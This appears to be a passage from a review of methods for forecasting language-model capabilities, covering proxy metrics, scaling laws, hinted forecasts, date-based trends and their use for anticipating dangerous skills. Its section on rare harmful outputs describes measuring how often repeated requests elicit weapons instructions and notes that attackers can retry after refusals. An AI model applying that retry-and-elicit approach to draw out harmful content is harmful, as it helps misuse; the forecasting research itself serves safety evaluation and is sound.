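In a newer approach, described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a problem with a worked solution and record what it predicts at each token of the solution. They calculate, for example, how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions, and how confident the model is when it prefers a different token. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics. A model can do well on these before it can solve the problem. Like p-vocab, the metrics need no list of wrong answers, but many of them still compare the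 solution's token with other tokens the model could predict.

Patel and colleagues used the metrics to rank 18 models on six hard tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual order, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Patel and colleagues fitted its ranking formula to many of the same models' scores on four of the tests before applying it to the other two. The best single metric, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. Patel and colleagues describe the solutions as expert-written, but in this experiment they used solutions written by three AI models and did not remove those with wrong answers.

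Ranking existing models is also a different task from forecasting a larger one. The researchers' forecasting test followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, through training. For ten multiple-choice tests, they fitted curves that predict accuracy from a proxy metric, using the first 80,000 training steps, and checked the predictions at 1.4 million steps. The proxy's average error was 2.4 points, against 5.9 for curves based on general loss and 5.5 for those based on compute. The proxy gave the best result on only five of the ten tests, but it avoided the largest errors.

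| Method | Compute of target relative to largest model or latest checkpoint in the fit | Tests | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, 7-billion-parameter target | about 80 times | 8 | 3.8 points |
| Two steps, 13-billion-parameter target | about 200 times | 8 | 4.2 points |
| Direct law | up to 6.7 times | 12 | 2.0 points |
| Proxy metric, one model during training | about 18 times | 10 | 2.4 points |

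The errors are not directly comparable, since the tests, models and forecasting distances all differ. Forecasting accuracy from a proxy also requires predicting the proxy's own future value. Patel and colleagues tested that step separately, and their average error over about four times the compute was 3 percent of the range the proxy covered during training. They have not shown that the method works across models of different sizes, or that it can forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tests used in the ranking experiment.

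## Forecasting dangerous skills

Schaeffer and colleagues gave safety as one reason for wanting better forecasts. They cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in their introduction, and write in an appendix that more predictable tests could help society prepare for the problems AI may cause, but could also help people who want to build harmful systems. They did not test any dangerous skill, so any conclusion about weapons or hacking drawn from their paper is an inference. The closest they came was MMLU's section on computer security, which consists of ordinary exam questions.

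### A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge

The inference applies most directly to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers left out questions whose answers would be dangerous in themselves and asked about closely related knowledge instead. Evaluators usually run it like MMLU, showing the model the answer options.

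Suppose four models of increasing size answer one such question as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-choices, correct choice | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| p-choices, strongest incorrect choice | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Margin | −1.30 | −0.69 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A safety team that recorded only accuracy would see no progress across the first three models. If many questions followed this pattern at once, the benchmark score would stay flat and then jump without warning. But the margin rises steadily toward zero, so a team that also recorded the probabilities could anticipate the change.

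False alarms are also possible. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct choice and 0.40 to one incorrect choice. Its successor still assigns 0.30 to the correct choice but spreads the rest almost evenly over the three incorrect ones. Accuracy on the question goes from 0 to 1, although the successor is no more confident of the hazardous fact. The successor may have learned that a tempting answer is wrong, which can be real knowledge and useful to someone trying to avoid a mistake. But the same shift can come from something trivial, such as a weaker preference for answers labeled D.

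Schaeffer et al. suggested that developers might track the probability a model assigns to the correct answer when the options are hidden. This can produce a different false alarm, because that probability also rises when models only get better at naming the right kind of chemical.

Such changes largely average out across a whole benchmark unless something affects many questions at once. They average out less in the smaller parts of WMDP. The chemistry part has only about 400 questions, so chance alone can move its score by two or three points.

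A high score also does not by itself show that a model has a dangerous ability. Some developers have published safety frameworks whose thresholds describe what a model could help a person do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without access to the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. A low multiple-choice score is some evidence that today's model could not provide such help. It is weaker evidence about the next model, because the score depends partly on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers, and that is hard to predict from scale.

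### Written answers

Most harmful uses involve text a model writes or actions it takes, and the 2024 paper studied neither. Three of the same researchers later studied written answers with Noam Levi. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Each model attempted each problem many times and was scored by pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

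A malicious user can retry after a failure, so even a low success rate can enable misuse. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The user still has to recognize which attempt succeeded. This is easier in hacking, where an attack works or fails immediately, than in biology.

They fitted the law that OpenAI had used for GPT-4's programming score, with a floor added:

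−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^α,

where E, A and α take different values for each k. In the backtest, they predicted the results of the largest Pythia model from cheaper ones. For 1 or 100 attempts per GSM8K problem, the forecast became reliable only when the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts it needed about a thirtieth. The fitted values of E, A and α also settled only within roughly this range.

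Even then, the error for a single attempt was about 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which can be a large error in the pass rate itself. If the true rate were 2 percent, the forecast could be 1.4 or 3 percent.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also fitted a second law, which replaces compute with the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. On GSM8K, its fitted values barely changed even when fitted to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On MATH, they were stable over only about a 100-fold range, less than for the compute law. The two laws were about equally accurate, but a forecaster who uses the second before training a model must also predict the probability that the model will give to the worked solution. The researchers tested only the Pythia family, because few public families have enough models at known levels of compute.

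### Skills that small models lack

For safety teams, the hardest case is a skill on which every affordable model scores about zero. A curve fitted to those scores could start rising at almost any scale. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by making the test easier in controlled steps. They put the first part of a correct solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences each token the tested model writes. The hint level H measures the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test.

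With enough help, even small models solve some problems, and accuracy rises smoothly with both help and compute. The researchers fitted one S-shaped surface to all the results:

accuracy = low + (high − low) × σ(a × log₁₀ C + b × H + c).

Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and "low" and "high" are fitted limits. The full formula also has a floor, so that accuracy can stay flat before it starts to rise. Help and compute are interchangeable. If b is four times a, for example, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 100. The small models' scores with hints therefore provide information about the part of the curve that larger models will reach without hints. To forecast a larger model's score on the real test, forecasters enter its compute and set H to zero.

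They tested the method on Delphi, a public series of models that use one training recipe. Without hints, models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent on GSM8K, while the largest, at 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9 percent. The researchers forecast that score to within 3 percentage points using the teacher method and only models of up to 10^20 FLOP. A standard curve fitted to the unhinted scores of the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced its error only to 12 points. The standard approach could also overestimate scores. When fitted to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it predicted nearly 100 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a model that scored 12 percent. Hints without a teacher reduced the error from 88 points to 3.

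Forecasting across a factor of 1,000 in compute improves on the hundredfold limit in the Pythia experiment, but it required repeated training runs as well as the hints. For most compute levels, the researchers trained three copies of each model from different random starting points and averaged their results. With one copy at each level, the mean error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Developers who train each small model once, as is common, should expect an error closer to 10.2 points.

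van Adrichem and colleagues name anticipating dangerous capabilities as a use for the method, but they tested it on mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Two features of the method could cause trouble in the move to dangerous skills. It needs a correct, written solution for every problem, and for a weapons task that document would itself be hazardous. Their main comparisons also leave out families in which every model scored zero on the original test. For mathematics that is reasonable, since there is nothing interesting to predict. A safety team would care about those families, because they would show how often the method predicts a skill that never appears.

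### Rare harmful outputs

A model can also pass a safety test because the test used too few requests. A developer may see a model refuse a thousand harmful requests, then release it to users who send billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what happens as the same model receives more requests, which is a different extrapolation from predicting a larger model's skills.

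The researchers begin with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it will show the harmful behavior. This probability can be one in a million even when every sampled reply is a refusal. The riskiest requests matter most. As the number of requests n grows, the highest probability expected among them rises, and its negative logarithm falls as a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

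Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies the value by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the value is 6.1 for 10,000 requests and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2 and 1.7 percent. A behavior that nobody saw in testing would then appear in about one of every 60 replies to the riskiest of the 100,000 requests.

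Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts of the riskiest request were that close 72 percent of the time, and 34 percent were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

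A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but the estimate is still more useful than treating a thousand refusals as proof of safety. The method assumes that real users send the same kinds of requests as the test, and it does not cover attackers who learn from each refusal. It also needs a finished model, so it can help developers decide whether to release a model but not whether to train one.

### Why compute may be the wrong axis

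Every forecast from compute assumes that the larger model will use roughly the same recipe as the smaller ones. This is true within a series of models built for forecasting, but much less true of successive commercial models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. A forecaster who knew only their compute would have missed most of the improvement.

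Training data is a large part of the change. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training texts and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved test scores as much as 12 times more compute did, and better designs as much as 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, 2025 data and designs match 2019 data and designs with 44 times the compute. The models were small and the tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

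Forecasting from loss instead of compute solves only part of the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers who had found few regular trends, relies on a finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities even if their size, architecture and tokenizer differ. This holds only if the pretraining data stays fixed. That is a serious restriction for dangerous skills, because a developer who adds more biology papers or computer code to the training text may change the relevant skill far more than the average loss.

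Training after pretraining breaks the link between pretraining loss and capability more visibly. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results. A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have rated the two models about equally capable.

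This became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss as a shared safety measure. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss remains informative when models have outgrown older tests. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game a limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They still think the proposal would help somewhat alongside other measures.

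### Forecasting by date

Some forecasters plot capability against date instead of compute or loss. The trend then includes the effects of better data, better algorithms, reinforcement learning and bigger budgets, which forecasters don't have to measure separately. They also don't need information from inside the companies.

The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270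 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Such a forecast depends heavily on the slope, and the slope has changed. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about seven hours. The newer figure comes from a harder set of tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the older trend was clearly too slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a similar acceleration in an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score on that index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

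Loss itself has recently broken from its trend over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data for a given recipe but do not predict how fast a company will improve its compute, data or recipe. But a forecaster who extrapolated loss by date would have been badly wrong, even though loss is unusually predictable from compute.

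Release dates can also be one step in a longer forecast. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting the scores of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They then used release dates to predict how people would rate a model's answers against other models', and used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, tests hacking skills, so this is one of the more direct attempts to forecast a dangerous ability. They made separate forecasts for agents with basic prompts and tools and for agents whose developers had optimized both, since what a determined user can get a model to do depends on more than its release date.

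### Early warning and testing

Forecasting is useful mainly because it gives developers time to act. Safeguards against misuse take months to build, and changing the training data is cheaper before a large run than after it. Forecasts can also show where to spend a testing budget. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at a simulated network attack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000, and rare failures show up only over many attempts. A team cannot run every such test on every saved copy of a model, but it could test more often when a cheap measure such as the margin starts to rise.

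The opposing argument is that a forecast predicts a test score under a known recipe, while the danger depends on the actual model and the people using it. Reinforcement learning or better tools can raise a model's abilities after the forecast. Forecasts can also understate or overstate the danger for reasons unrelated to scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do much worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when a program checks the result, so a forecast of the automatic score can overstate what a model can do in practice.

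These positions conflict less than they seem to, because testing a model early requires less evidence than skipping a test. A forecast that a model may have a dangerous skill can justify earlier testing even if such forecasts are often wrong, since a false alarm mainly wastes money and time. Skipping a test because the forecast is low requires much more confidence. In the Delphi experiment, the standard curve predicted a score of about 13 percent for a model that scored 26 percent, even though the experiment used a single recipe and a public benchmark, and no one was trying to elicit better performance from the model.
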